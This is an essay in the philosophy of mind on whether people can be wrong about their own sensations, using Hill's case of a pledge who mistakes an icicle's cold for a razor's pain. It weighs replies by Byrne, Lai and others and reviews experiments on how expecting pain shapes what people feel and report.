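Both of these cases are hypothetical. Hill also argues that people often do misjudge their sensations, or are at least disposed to. Experiments show that people regularly confuse similar colours, tones and tastes. The subjects are usually judging external things, such as a light or a liquid, so the experiments don't test introspection directly. But Hill reasons that people would be unlikely to confuse two liquids if they could accurately judge the tastes the liquids produced in them.

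This reasoning has a gap. Two different liquids may produce the same taste in someone, and then she will confuse the liquids even if she is never wrong about how they taste to her. Or the same liquid may taste slightly different to her from one sip to the next. In either case, her mistakes about the liquids don't show that she is mistaken about her sensations. Hill needs cases in which the two sensations differ and she still confuses them.

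Churchland has an example that comes closer. Blindfolded people are surprisingly bad at telling lime sherbet from orange. A woman who expects orange may confidently say that she has the taste orange sherbet normally produces, although she is eating lime. When she then tastes real orange sherbet, still blindfolded, she takes back what she said. This suggests that the two sherbets tasted different to her all along. It isn't proof, because tasting the orange might have changed how she remembered the lime.

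He also describes experiments in which people identify long sensations almost perfectly, but their accuracy falls toward chance as the duration approaches zero. This is relevant to the pledge, who is wrong only for a split second. But the experimenters infer what the sensation should be from how they produced it, so a defender can say that a very brief stimulus doesn't produce its usual sensation. These findings make error about sensations likely but don't establish it. The defender can answer each finding separately, but each time has to suppose that the sensation varied in just the way needed to match the judgment.

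### Hill's reasons against self-intimation

Hill gives three reasons for rejecting the claim that people necessarily believe they have the sensations they have. One is that when Ruth believes she is in pain, her pain normally causes her belief, and Hill holds that it is logically possible for a cause to exist without its effect. So her pain could exist without the belief.

This argument works only against self-intimation. An argument against infallibility would need the premise that the belief could exist without the pain, as in Baier's suggestion that a brain might produce the belief alone. As with the distinct-existences argument, someone could also reply that a state that failed to cause the belief would not count as a pain, just as a sore patch caused by a lamp would not count as sunburn. The comparison is doubtful, though, because "pain" seems to describe how a state feels rather than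 what it causes people to believe.

Hill's next reason is that errors of judgment also count against self-intimation, since the pledge overlooks his sensation of cold. This reason is only as strong as the initiation case.

Finally, Hill thinks that people leave many of their sensations unclassified. When they look back on a recent visual experience, they have firm beliefs about the parts they attended to and only the vaguest idea of the rest. A defender could say that they did have beliefs about the rest and forgot them, or that the unattended parts were themselves vague. This seems the most persuasive of the three reasons, because it doesn't depend on an unusual story or a principle about causation. It would be strange if everyone formed a separate belief about every detail of what they saw and then immediately forgot nearly all of them.

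Hill also argues against defining a conscious experience as a mental state whose owner knows with certainty that it exists, as some philosophers have tried to do. This definition fails if there are sensations about which nobody forms a belief. A weaker definition would require only that the owner *could* know this with certainty. Hill replies that a young baby has visual sensations but probably lacks the concept of existence, so it couldn't know that they exist. The baby also couldn't recognize all the unfamiliar qualities of those sensations unless the necessary concepts were innate or the baby could acquire them at the moment of using them.

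### The two replacement principles

Hill doesn't think that the traditional theses are worthless. He offers two weaker principles in their place, and describes them as "refreshingly free from major flaws". Each is supposed to hold as a matter of logical necessity:

- **Direct Awareness Thesis:** If a person believes that one of her current sensations has a certain phenomenal quality, and she bases her belief on that sensation, then appearances have not misled her.
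- **Manifest Nature Thesis:** Suppose that one of a person's current sensations has a certain phenomenal quality. If she believes either that it has the quality or that it doesn't, bases this belief on the sensation, and makes no error of judgment, then she believes that it has the quality.

The Direct Awareness Thesis doesn't guarantee that any belief is true. It only rules out misleading appearances as an explanation of mistakes. The pledge bases his belief on his sensation of cold and gets it wrong, but the thesis still holds in his case because his expectation misled him, not an appearance.

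Even this much may not be substantial, depending on what "bases" means. If a belief is based on a sensation only when no representation comes between the two, the thesis is close to trivial. If a belief can also be based on a sensation through intermediate representations, the thesis has real content, because it contradicts something Armstrong accepted. But then it is doubtful that the thesis is *necessarily* true. Hill argues that an inner scanner would be superfluous and would fit badly with how attention feels. At most, this shows that human beings don't have one, not that a creature with a misleading scanner is logically impossible.

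The Manifest Nature Thesis looks like a replacement for self-intimation, but it applies only to someone who already has a belief one way or the other. Ruth's unnoticed ache is therefore no exception to it. The thesis also follows from the Direct Awareness Thesis, if Hill's two kinds of error are the only kinds:

1. Suppose that Ruth's sensation is a pain, that she has based a belief on it about whether it is a pain, and that she has made no error of judgment.
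2. If she believed that it wasn't a pain, her belief would be false.
3. Her mistake would then be either an error of ignorance or an error of judgment.
4. The Direct Awareness Thesis rules out an error of ignorance, and step 1 rules out an error of judgment.
5. So she believes that it is a pain.

Similar reasoning leads to a principle about false positives that Hill doesn't state. If someone believes that a sensation is a pain, bases that belief on the sensation, and makes no error of judgment, then the sensation is a pain. This is probably the closest Hill's view comes to infallibility. The principle doesn't apply to the pledge, because on Hill's account the pledge makes an error of judgment.

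Step 3 is the weak point. If "error of judgment" means any mistake that misleading appearances don't explain, the two kinds of error cover every mistake by definition. But then the Manifest Nature Thesis adds to the Direct Awareness Thesis only the claim that people who make no other mistake are right.

The thesis becomes more interesting if "error of judgment" means a mistake due to causes such as haste, inattention or expectation. It then implies that a calm, attentive and unbiased person can't be wrong about her own sensation. Churchland's example of someone whose damaged nerves suddenly recover, after fifty years without feeling pain or touch, counts against this. He may attend carefully to a new sensation, without expecting anything in particular, and still misidentify it because he no longer remembers what the different kinds of sensation are like. Hill could call this an error of judgment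 too, since he says only that such errors are *usually* due to inattention or expectation. But the more causes he adds, the less useful the thesis is for deciding when to trust introspection.

### Hill's later theory of pain

In 1988 Hill held that with sensations "the appearance is the reality", and presented this partly as a teaching of common sense. In his book *Consciousness* (2009) he came to think that common sense about pain is incoherent. *Hmm… Hill on the paradox of pain* (Byrne 2011) examines the argument.

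In his later work, Hill defends a perceptual theory, on which someone who has a pain in her toe is perceiving a disturbance in her toe. Byrne compares pain to a warning light on a car's dashboard that indicates a fault in the engine. Normally, a person can fail to perceive something that is there, or seem to perceive something that isn't. So if people perceive pains, there should be pains that nobody feels, and hallucinations of pain.

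According to Hill, ordinary thinking about pain excludes both possibilities by means of two principles:

- **(A)** If a person is in pain, then she has an experience that gives her grounds for judging that she is in pain.
- **(B)** If a person has an experience that gives her grounds for judging that she is in pain, then she is in pain.

Hill calls the conflict between these principles and the perceptual theory the paradox of pain. He concludes that nothing can satisfy the concept of pain, just as nothing can satisfy the concept of a round square, and that the word "pain" therefore doesn't refer to anything. He recommends replacing the concept of pain with separate concepts for the disturbance in the body, the experience of the disturbance, and the emotional response to it.

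To explain why people accept (A) and (B), Hill says that two rules govern the ordinary concept of pain. A person is fully entitled to judge "I am in pain" if she is having an experience of pain, and not entitled to if she isn't. Anyone who follows these rules has no motive to distinguish real pains from apparent ones. He thinks the concept has these rules because the experience, not the bodily disturbance, directly controls how much people suffer, so the experience is more important to track.

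Byrne doubts that the rules would lead people to accept (B). Someone might always judge that she is in pain when she has an experience of pain, and still think that she is too gullible. Or she might think that her experiences are a perfect guide to her own pains, but that other people's experiences are not a perfect guide to theirs. Even if she thought that everyone's experiences were a perfect guide, she need not think that this was a necessary truth. Byrne adds that people could keep track of their experiences of pain with the concept *experience of pain*, which Hill regards as coherent, so they would not need an incoherent concept.

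Byrne thinks (A) and (B) are true and there is no paradox. On his view, being in pain is just having an experience of pain, so a man with a phantom limb is in pain. Similarly, a person can feel hot without being hot. Both principles then amount to "If a person is in pain, she is in pain", which is compatible with the perceptual theory. People can still use phrases like "a pain in my foot" to refer to a bodily disturbance.

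This leaves what Byrne calls the puzzle of pain. People are inclined to think that nobody could have a pain in her foot without feeling it, and that nobody could hallucinate one. On the perceptual theory these inclinations are mistaken, and Byrne doesn't explain where they come from. He suspects that they aren't specific to pain, since people think the same way about afterimages and painless tingles. Byrne's solution seems better than Hill's, because on Byrne's view people's ordinary statements that they are in pain are still true, and the puzzle remains even if Hill is right that the concept of pain is incoherent.

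On the perceptual theory, Hill's earlier claim that appearance is reality is false of bodily disturbances, since an experience can misrepresent what is happening in someone's toe. The claim may still be true of the experience itself. But both it and (B) concern felt appearances, so neither guarantees that the pledge's belief is true unless he really has an experience of pain.

The case conflicts with one reading of Hill's later rules. Byrne takes the second rule to mean that someone who has the concept of pain *will not* judge that she is in pain unless she is having an experience of pain. If that were true, the pledge could not make the mistake Hill attributes to him. But Hill's wording is about entitlement, and people sometimes make judgments they are not entitled to make. On that wording, the pledge breaks the rule for a split second, and the later theory is consistent with the case.

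## Whether the pledge had a false belief about a sensation

Hill's argument requires a moment at which the pledge feels only cold but believes, by introspection, that he is in pain. Defenders of infallibility can redescribe that moment so that he makes no such mistake. Some of these redescriptions plausibly fit many real people in his position. But the thesis is that such a mistake is impossible, so a redescription defends it only if it fits every possible pledge, including any invented as a counterexample.

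### A cry without a belief

Perhaps the pledge cried out from reflex or fear and had no belief about his sensations. Lai (2006), in *A Defense of Incorrigibility and Self-Intimation*, describes a similar case, which shows that a scream is weak evidence of such a belief. An army officer named Roger refuses to talk to his captors. One of them, Brutus, threatens to scald him with boiling water, then splashes water from a kettle over his bare back. Neither man knows that the water isn't even warm. Roger screams as if he were in great pain. Moments later he realizes that the water is harmless, but he keeps screaming so that Brutus won't fetch another kettle. His scream may sound the same throughout, although by the end he knows he hasn't been scalded.

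A more radical view is that even the words "I am in pain" are only an exclamation, like "Ow!", and don't describe or assert anything. Ellis (2012), in *Sensation, Introspection, and the Phenomenal*, says that people sometimes attribute this view to Wittgenstein, and rejects it as a caricature. The view would protect the pledge from error, since an exclamation is neither true nor false. But the infallibility thesis would then hold only because there were no judgments for it to cover.

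A fallibilist, who thinks that people can be wrong about their sensations, will answer that the pledge changes his mind when he decides that the sensation is *really* one of cold. To change his mind, he must have had an earlier belief and not merely screamed. This answer isn't conclusive, because the pledge might have formed his first belief about the sensation only when he began to think about it. Similarly, someone who wakes to a loud bang may leap out of bed and only then wonder what the noise was.

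Barz prefers to speak of judging instead of believing, because a belief is normally a standing disposition, while a judgment happens at a particular time. A brief false judgment by the pledge would be enough for the counterexample. People can recognize a friend's voice from a syllable or two, so it seems possible to classify a sensation as pain in a split second. The defender of infallibility therefore needs more than the fact that people often scream without classifying anything, since that doesn't show that nobody could classify a sensation so quickly.

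If the pledge only screamed, pain did not appear to him, either as a feeling or as a belief, so his case would not test whether such appearances can mislead.

### A belief about his throat

Jackson answered Don Locke's poker story by saying that the victim may be wrong only about what is touching him. Similarly, the pledge might believe that a razor has cut his throat and have no belief about how it feels. Even the thought "There's a pain in my throat!" could be about the throat, because "pain" can also mean bodily damage. This reading is especially natural on the perceptual theory that Byrne discusses, since a person who perceives a disturbance in her toe usually thinks about her toe and not about her mind.

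This is probably true of part of what the pledge believed. A man who has just seen a razor will worry more about whether his throat has been cut than about his sensations. But the pledge's second thoughts are about how the touch feels.

The fallibilist can also use an example without an injury. Suppose a volunteer expects a device on her arm to deliver a painful but harmless pulse of heat, but it delivers a brief chill instead. If she thinks "That hurts", she can't be thinking about damage, because she doesn't believe there is any.

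On this reading, it appears to the pledge that he is injured, in the sense that he believes he is. This belief is false, but it doesn't bear on whether someone can seem to be in pain when she is not.

### A real pain that passed

The threat of the razor might have made the icicle hurt, as Loonat's reply to Hill suggests. In a similar example from Langland-Hassan, a dental patient who fears the approaching drill cries out in pain, although the dentist has already removed any nerve it could hit. Finding out how often such things happen would take laboratory experiments on expectation.

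The defender does better to say that the pledge's expectation, which he had before anything touched him, turned the touch into a pain, and that the pain then caused his belief that he was in pain. If the belief had instead produced the pain, and had taken any time to do so, there would have been a moment when he believed he was in pain but was not.

Even this version doesn't establish infallibility. As Langland-Hassan says, the thesis requires that false positives be impossible, and beliefs don't affect sensations regularly enough to guarantee that, as the Müller-Lyer figure shows. Suppose it were a psychological law that any expectation strong enough to make someone believe she is in pain also makes her feel pain. Nobody would then make the pledge's mistake, but it would still be logically possible. The law would support only one of the weaker kinds of privileged access that Alston distinguished.

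Hill observes that attending to a pain usually makes it worse for a while. This is a small reason to doubt that the pledge was in pain. The pledge attends to his sensation while he is still blindfolded, and he finds that it is a sensation of cold. If the threat had been producing a pain, we would expect the pain to get worse at first. The defender can reply that the pledge's fear faded when no cut came, and that the pain faded with it.

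On this reading, the pledge feels pain and believes that he does, so his belief is true. This is the best supported reply for a defender of infallibility, since expectation can plausibly make a touch hurt. But that only gives us reason to think that some pledges would be in pain, not that all of them must be.

### A true belief and a false memory

The pledge might instead have been in pain at first and misremembered it a moment later. When he corrects himself, he judges both that he feels cold now and that he felt this way all along. Only the judgment about the past conflicts with his original belief. A defender of infallibility can therefore accept every judgment he makes about what he is feeling at the time and attribute the mistake to his memory, which the thesis doesn't cover.

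This appeal to memory works only if the infallibility thesis is limited to present sensations and excludes those that have just ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection allows that introspection may also cover the immediate past. If it does, the pledge's later judgment about how the icicle felt a moment ago may be introspective too. Since that judgment contradicts his original one, at least one introspective judgment would then be false.

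Ellis gives a reason not to fully trust the pledge's second thoughts. He asks his readers to notice how their clothes feel against some part of their skin, and then asks whether they had that feeling before he mentioned it. He thinks they have at least as much reason to believe that introspecting created the feeling as that it was already there. If so, what the pledge finds when he contemplates his sensation may not be what was there at the start. But creating a faint feeling of cloth is very different from replacing a pain with a feeling of cold.

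Fear and expectation could explain why the pledge's first judgment was wrong, but nothing in the story explains why his memory would fail within a few seconds. He also corrects himself before he sees the icicle, so he is not adjusting his memory to fit it. If his memory is false, he did have a felt appearance of pain at first, and his original belief was true. This is possible, but there is little reason to believe it except a prior commitment to infallibility.

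### A belief that came from expectation

Lai defends infallibility without claiming that Roger was in pain. He thinks a false belief made Roger scream, but that Roger had formed it before the water touched him, when he expected to feel the pain of scalding. At the moment of contact, Roger also had a true introspective belief that the water he felt wasn't scalding, but his expectation overwhelmed it. Lai's evidence is that Roger soon realized his mistake, which Lai thinks would have been impossible without an accurate introspective belief.

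This evidence is weak, because Roger needs an accurate belief only when he corrects himself. Someone who overlooks her keys on a table and then finds them at a second glance didn't believe all along that they were there. Roger did have the experience of harmless water from the start, and Lai may be mistaking this experience for a belief about it. Barz cites Ernest Sosa's distinction between *experiencing-awareness*, which a person has of an experience just by undergoing it, and *noticing-awareness*, which requires judging that the experience is present and of a certain kind. Roger could have the first kind of awareness of his experience without the second. *Hidden Qualia*, a paper about sensations that introspection might miss, similarly assumes that feeling a certain way is not even partly a matter of believing that one feels that way.

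Lai concedes more to the fallibilist in his other example. A blindfolded taster, told to expect a sweet black liquid, takes a sip of vinegar. Lai grants that for a very brief moment the taster might believe that his experience seems sweet to him. That would be a false belief about his current experience, not a false prediction. Lai denies only that the belief is *introspective*, on the grounds that it resulted from strong anticipation.

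Lai reports that in 2000 Robert Francescotti gave a slightly different answer to the fraternity case. Francescotti accepts that the pledge made a mistaken introspective report, but he claims infallibility only for "introspectively proper" reports, which contain nothing except the data of introspection. The pledge's report wasn't proper, because it resulted partly from his expectation.

Both answers require a way to tell which beliefs are introspective, or properly so, without first checking whether they are true. Suppose a man says he never misses at darts, but whenever a dart lands outside the bullseye, he says it slipped and wasn't a proper throw. Nobody can refute him, but we learn nothing about his aim from his claim.

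Barz therefore refuses to define introspective judgments as infallible ones, because the infallibility thesis would then be trivially true. He also avoids taking a definition from an existing theory of introspection, since these theories typically imply that people have privileged access to their own minds or rule it out. He proposes a neutral criterion instead. A judgment is introspective if:

1. the person could express it by saying "I am in ... now", with an everyday term for a mental state in the gap;
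2. she doesn't base it on any conscious inference; and
3. it rests on something like attention to her current mental states.

Some false beliefs about pain clearly fail this test. Goldstick imagines wounded soldiers who deny feeling pain until medical experts persuade them that the state of their nerves means they "really" are in pain. If the experts are lying, the soldiers' belief may be false, but they have inferred it from what the experts told them. A pledge's belief would also fail if he had reasoned that razors hurt and so he must be in pain.

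The pledge in Hill's story could say "I am in pain now", and he has no time to reason, so he meets the first two conditions. It is less clear whether he attends to his sensation. Barz added the condition about attention to exclude cases in which neuroscientists push a button that makes someone judge that she is in a certain mental state. The pledge's expectation might have caused his judgment in a similar way.

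We can test this by asking what the pledge would have thought if the fraternity members had brushed his throat with a feather. If he would still have thought he was in pain, his judgment depended little on what he felt and probably didn't rest on attention to his sensation. But a different pledge might recognize a feather immediately and mistake only a sudden, sharp chill for pain. His expectation makes him quicker to apply the concept of pain, as Hill suggested, but he applies it because of what he feels. He seems to meet all three conditions, and his judgment is still false.

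Expectation contributes to ordinary perceptual mistakes in the same way. A woman waiting for her brother at a station may mistake a stranger in a similar coat for him. She wouldn't have made the mistake if she hadn't been expecting him, but she still formed her belief by looking.

In *Introspection and Belief*, Caporuscio (2021) distinguishes two kinds of judgment in a way that avoids the darts player's trick. She thinks judgments like "I am feeling this" are infallible because they depend only on the mental state they are about, but they convey very little. Informative judgments, such as that a tingling in one's back is a pain and not an itch from one's clothes, also depend on what else a person knows. She thinks people form these judgments much as they form beliefs about the weather, and can be wrong in similar ways. On this view, the pledge could truly judge "I am feeling this" and falsely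 judge "This is pain" at the same moment, and both judgments would be introspective.

The appeal to expectation is right about some pledges, but a defender who uses it to exclude every mistaken pledge is counting beliefs as introspective only if they are true. When the appeal is right, the pledge has a believed appearance of pain without a felt one, so the defender still has to give up the claim that people are in pain whenever they are inclined to believe that they are. She can keep only the claim about felt appearances and the thesis about introspective beliefs.

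### Changing the story

Some of these readings depend on details that a fallibilist can change. Consider three variations:

- **A slow touch.** The members lay the ice gently against the pledge's throat and hold it there for several seconds, and all that time he believes that it hurts.
- **A calm report.** They ask him to describe how the touch feels. He says in an ordinary voice, "It's a sharp pain", and then, "No, it's only cold."
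- **A lasting doubt.** He thinks at first that he is in pain, then wonders whether he was, and never makes up his mind.

| Reading | Slow touch | Calm report | Lasting doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| He only screamed | Less plausible | Very implausible | Less plausible, since he has a belief to doubt |
| His belief was about his throat | No change | Very implausible | Depends on what he doubts |
| Expectation caused a real pain | More plausible | No change | More plausible |
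| He misremembers a real pain | Less plausible | No change | Unnecessary, since he never decides that it was only cold |
| His belief was not introspective | Less plausible | Less plausible | No change |

The slow touch gives the pledge time to form a belief and to attend to what he feels. But ice hurts when it stays on the skin, so this variation also makes a real pain more likely. To avoid this, the fallibilist could replace the ice with a cool spoon, but the longer the pledge attends to what he feels, the harder it is to believe that he would keep making the same mistake.

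The pledge's lasting doubt also gives each side some support. He must have believed something, because a scream is not something a person can doubt. But the doubt also weakens the case that his belief was false, because the main evidence that he felt only cold was his own later verdict, and a pledge who is still in doubt gives no verdict.

The calm report is the most useful variation for the fallibilist, because the pledge says how the touch feels in answer to a question that directs his attention to it. The defender can still say that the pledge was in pain at first, and that the pain then faded or he forgot it. Changing the pledge's words further wouldn't rule this out, because he could say the same things whether a pain had faded or he had misjudged a chill. The fallibilist therefore has to stipulate that this pledge felt cold throughout. A story can stipulate anything that isn't contradictory,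 so the defender now has to argue that a pledge like this is impossible.

### Burns, tickles and cold

Lai argues that such mistakes are impossible. If you press your hand against a hot kettle and attend to the experience, he thinks, you logically couldn't believe by introspection that it seems to you like a tickle or a caress. He also asks you to imagine writing in a quiet study when a car horn blares outside. He expects most people to find it incoherent that your experience could seem to you to be of a loud horn while you believed, on introspecting, that it seemed to be of gently flowing water. He thinks mistakes about experience seem conceivable only because we imagine other people making them.

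Lai admits that he has no conclusive argument against the fallibilist and aims for a stalemate. He thinks a stalemate is enough because he considers infallibility the default position. He finds infallibility even more intuitive than the claim that torturing infants for recreation is wrong, so he leaves it to critics to argue against it.

The difficulty of imagining one's own present mistake about pain doesn't show that the mistake is impossible. "I believe that I am in pain, but I'm not" is a very strange thing to think about oneself, but "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" is just as strange, and it can easily be true of someone. The strangeness also disappears in the past tense. "A moment ago I believed that I was in pain, but I only felt cold" makes sense, and it is more or less what the pledge concludes.

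A better explanation of the kettle example's appeal is that understanding a concept requires applying it correctly in clear cases. If someone calmly and repeatedly described burns as tickles, we would doubt that she knew what a tickle was. But people who understand a concept can still misapply it occasionally, just as people who can add sometimes get a sum wrong, especially when they are in a hurry or think they already know the answer.

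A slip is also much more likely with cold and pain than with a burn and a tickle. A sudden chill and a light cut are both sharp and unpleasant, and both make people flinch. Nothing in Lai's kettle and horn examples leads the person to expect a tickle or flowing water. When he does add a misleading expectation, in the vinegar case, he allows that the taster may briefly believe that his experience seems sweet, although vinegar tastes nothing like sugar. It is hard to see why the pledge couldn't make a smaller mistake under a greater threat. A defender could still plausibly claim that no competent, attentive person takes a severe burn for a tickle, but that claim doesn't cover a frightened man who mistakes a moment of cold for pain.

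## Experiments on people who expect pain

If the threat of the razor made the icicle hurt, the pledge was right to believe that he was in pain. In experiments, psychologists often lead volunteers to expect pain and then give them a milder stimulus or none.

*The meaning of pain influences its experienced intensity* (Arntz and Claassens, 2004) reports the experiment closest to the initiation. The researchers placed a very cold metal bar against the necks of 31 healthy students, telling some that it was hot and others that it was cold. The students who heard "hot" seem to have believed it, since they rated the bar as hotter. They also rated it as more painful. A statistical analysis suggested that the label affected pain ratings by changing how much damage the students thought the bar might do.

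The pledge thinks a blade is cutting him, so the cold-bar experiment is good evidence that the threat could have worsened any pain the icicle caused. It is weaker evidence that the threat could have turned a painless chill into pain, because a bar cold enough to injure skin may well have hurt all the students.

In *The context of a noxious stimulus affects the pain it evokes*, Moseley and Arntz touched a rod at −20°C to one hand of each volunteer for half a second, which is almost as short as the pledge's contact with the ice. A red cue suggested that the rod was hot, and a blue cue suggested that it was cold. The rod hurt more with the red cue. But it was also much colder than an icicle on someone's throat.

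Expecting pain doesn't always have this effect. In *Indirect Acquisition of Pain-Related Fear*, participants watched a video of people who grimaced when they touched a metal bar of one colour and looked neutral when they touched a bar of another. Afterwards the participants feared the first bar more and expected it to hurt more. But once they were repeatedly touching the cold bars themselves, they no longer believed that one was more painful than the other.

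### Pain reports without a painful stimulus

Other experiments have used no painful stimulus. Schweiger and Parducci (1981), in *Nocebo*, told 34 college students that an electric current was passing through their heads. There was no current, but more than two-thirds of the students reported mild headaches. It made no difference whether the instructions emphasized headaches or mentioned them only as a possible side effect.

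Bayer and colleagues (1991), in *Situational and psychophysiological factors in psychologically induced pain*, used a sham stimulator with a dial. Half of the people who expected a current through their heads reported pain, and their ratings rose as the experimenters turned up the dial. The experimenters tried to discourage lying in one group, but this didn't significantly reduce reports of pain.

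A quarter of the people never connected to the machine also reported pain when asked to. Some may have noticed a slight ache they already had, and others may have felt that the experimenters wanted an answer. So expecting a current probably explains only part of the 50% figure.

A headache is also an imperfect model for the pledge's pain, because it can build up gradually and have an ordinary cause. In another experiment with a sham current, *Anxiety in experimentally induced somatoform symptoms* (1993), ratings of anxiety and pain rose in parallel. An anxious person may tense the muscles of her head and neck until they hurt. That pain would be real, but it would take longer to develop than the pledge's split second.

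*In search of conditioned pain* (Kang, Van Ryckeghem and colleagues, 2023) looked for pain that comes and goes more quickly. Volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets showing live video of their hands. A virtual experimenter touched a spot on or near one hand with a blue or a yellow pen. The volunteers often received a weak electric pulse, which felt like a pin prick, with one colour but never with the other. After each touch, they said whether they had felt a pulse. A "false alarm" is a trial on which someone reported a pulse when there was none.

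| Experiment | Volunteers | Where the pen touched | False alarms, painful colour | False alarms, harmless colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Beside the hand | 8 of 920 (0.87%) | 6 of 1,472 (0.41%) |
| 2 | 28 | On the hand | 16 of 1,120 (1.43%) | 6 of 1,792 (0.33%) |
| 3 | 21 | On the hand, after a warning that one colour "will cause you pain" | 33 of 840 (3.93%) | 22 of 1,344 (1.64%) |

In experiment 1 the colours made no reliable difference to the number of false alarms. In experiments 2 and 3 false alarms were more common with the painful colour, and in experiment 3 the volunteers were "definitely" sure of 15 of the 33 false alarms. Even then, they usually noticed when a brief pain they expected didn't come, correctly reporting no pulse on about 96% of the trials with the painful colour and no pulse.

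The pledge was probably much more frightened than the volunteers, who rated their fear of the painful colour at between 2 and 3 out of 10 on average. The low rates in these experiments may therefore not apply to someone who expects a razor. The pledge also had an ice cube on his throat that he could mistake for a cut, whereas the volunteers often had no stimulus at all.

Kang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which learning to expect pain might affect someone. It might make a painful stimulus hurt more, make a harmless stimulus hurt, or produce pain with no stimulus. The experiments with the cold bar and the cold rod mainly test whether a painful stimulus can hurt more, while those with the sham currents and the pens test whether pain can occur with no stimulus. If the icicle was harmless, the pledge's case concerns the second possibility, that a harmless stimulus can hurt.

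### Ice, paradoxical heat and the thermal grill

Whether the icicle was harmless depends partly on how long it stayed on his throat. Skin is normally a little above 30°C, and for many people cooling starts to hurt at around 10 to 15°C, although people differ widely. Ice can cool skin that far, but the nerve endings lie below the surface and take time to cool. A very brief touch is therefore likely to feel sharply cold, and an ache may follow if the ice stays in place. That pain can become severe. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, a patient who put his hand in very cold water reported extreme pain that peaked within the first minute.

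The physiology therefore supports the critic's version of the story if the members touch the pledge only briefly with a blunt ice cube, but it doesn't guarantee that he felt no pain.

The pledge might also have felt *paradoxical heat*, a sensation of warmth or heat when the skin is cooled. Testers see it most often when they alternate warming and cooling. If the icicle briefly felt hot, he could more easily have mistaken the sensation for an injury. But a feeling of heat need not be painful, so his belief that he was in pain could still have been false.

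The *thermal grill* shows that harmless temperatures can cause real discomfort. It consists of alternating warm and cool bars, typically at about 40°C and 20°C. Neither set hurts by itself, but people who lay a hand across both often feel burning, and some find it painful. According to one common explanation, cold signals normally suppress a burning sensation in the central nervous system, and the warm bars weaken those signals.

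A critic of infallibility therefore can't infer that the pledge felt no pain merely because the ice was too mild to injure him. The grill differs from his case, though, because it uses warm bars and he was touched only with ice. The burning also doesn't depend on a false belief, since someone who knows that all the bars are harmless can still feel it.

### Why a rating can't separate pain from a judgment about pain

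Suppose a student who thinks the bar is hot rates her pain 6 out of 10, and would have rated it 4 if she had thought it was cold. Perhaps the bar hurts her more because she thinks it is hot. Or it may hurt the same either way, but she judges the pain worse because she expects a burn. Or she may know the pain is mild and say "6" because she thinks the experimenter wants a high number. Only the second possibility involves a false belief about a sensation.

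Wager (2005) similarly asks whether placebos, which work only because people expect them to, change the sensing of a harmful stimulus, the experience of pain, or only what people report in order to comply. He suggests that the strongest effect may be on the experience, but a lower pain rating doesn't by itself show this.

Researchers often use *signal detection theory* to separate how well someone can tell two kinds of event apart from how willing she is to report one of them. Suppose the strength of a sensation on each trial is a number X. It varies from trial to trial in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 when there is no painful stimulus and d′ ("d-prime") when there is one. The person says "pain" whenever X is higher than her criterion, k. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

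- False-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)
- Hit rate = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

A "hit" is a report of pain when there is a painful stimulus, and a "false alarm" is a report of pain when there isn't one. From the rates of hits and false alarms, a researcher can calculate both a person's criterion for reporting pain (k) and her ability to distinguish painful stimuli from others (d′). If she says "pain" more often after a threat but d′ stays the same, her criterion may have changed while her sensations haven't.

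This doesn't follow. Suppose d′ is 3 and the criterion, k, is normally 2. A threat might lower the criterion to 1 without changing the sensations, or it might add 1 to the strength of every sensation without changing the criterion.

| Situation | Says "pain" without a painful stimulus | Says "pain" with a painful stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Threat lowers the criterion by 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% |
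| Threat adds 1 to every sensation | 15.9% | 97.7% |

The two effects of the threat produce the same answers, because X + 1 is greater than 2 exactly when X is greater than 1. So Hill's suggestion that fear lowers the threshold for applying the concept of pain can lead to the same predictions as the defender's claim that fear makes the touch hurt. A change in d′ would be more informative, because moving the criterion can't change d′ in this model. But an unchanged d′ doesn't show that the sensations were unchanged.

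Kang and colleagues accept that their volunteers may have been more inclined to say "yes" with the painful colour. They suggest that future experimenters could penalize false alarms, reward correct answers and let people give no answer when unsure. This would discourage careless reports. But someone who honestly mistakes an ordinary feeling in her hand for a prick would still say "yes", and so would someone whose expectation had produced a real pricking sensation.

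### What brain scans add

Brain scans give researchers evidence besides people's reports. In *The subjective experience of pain*, Koyama and colleagues (2005) found that people who expected less heat pain than usual reported less pain and had less activity in several brain regions that respond to pain. Expecting more pain didn't raise their ratings, but later experiments did find that effect. In *Negative expectations interfere with the analgesic effect of safety cues on pain*, for example, people rated moderate stimuli as more painful when they expected intense ones.

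However, Koyama and colleagues found that activity in the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex also rose with the amount of pain people *expected*. A scan of the pledge could therefore show this activity whether he was in pain or only dreading it. The patient who felt extreme pain in cold water had extensive damage to both his insula and his anterior cingulate cortex, so someone can apparently be in severe pain without much of the usual activity there.

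Researchers have since developed more specific measures. One is the *neurologic pain signature*, a pattern of activity across many parts of the brain that gets stronger as a painful stimulus becomes more intense. It doesn't respond to several kinds of unpleasant but painless experience.

*Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain* (Necka, Akintola and colleagues, 2025) used the signature to study expectations like the pledge's. The researchers taught 40 volunteers that one sound meant high pain and another meant low pain. Then, without telling them, they applied the same medium heat after both sounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the volunteers rated the heat 4.34 on average after the "high pain" sound and 2.87 after the "low pain" sound. The signature was also stronger after the "high pain" sound.

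This favours the view that expectation doesn't only change what people report. But the change in the signature didn't statistically account for the change in the ratings, while activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex did. Activity in the right operculum, a region that responds to painful heat, also helped account for it. So the volunteers may have both felt more pain and judged it differently. They also knew that 2 on the scale marked the point at which heat becomes painful, and both averages are above 2, so on average the sounds affected how much the heat hurt, not whether it hurt.

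The evidence from placebos points more towards later processing. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, gave 392 people an inert cream described as a painkiller. The cream lowered their average rating of painful heat by about 30% but had no detectable effect on the neurologic pain signature. The main analysis gave odds of 23 to 1 in favour of no effect. The cream did reduce a second pattern of activity that reflects the brain's own contributions to pain rather than the strength of the stimulus.

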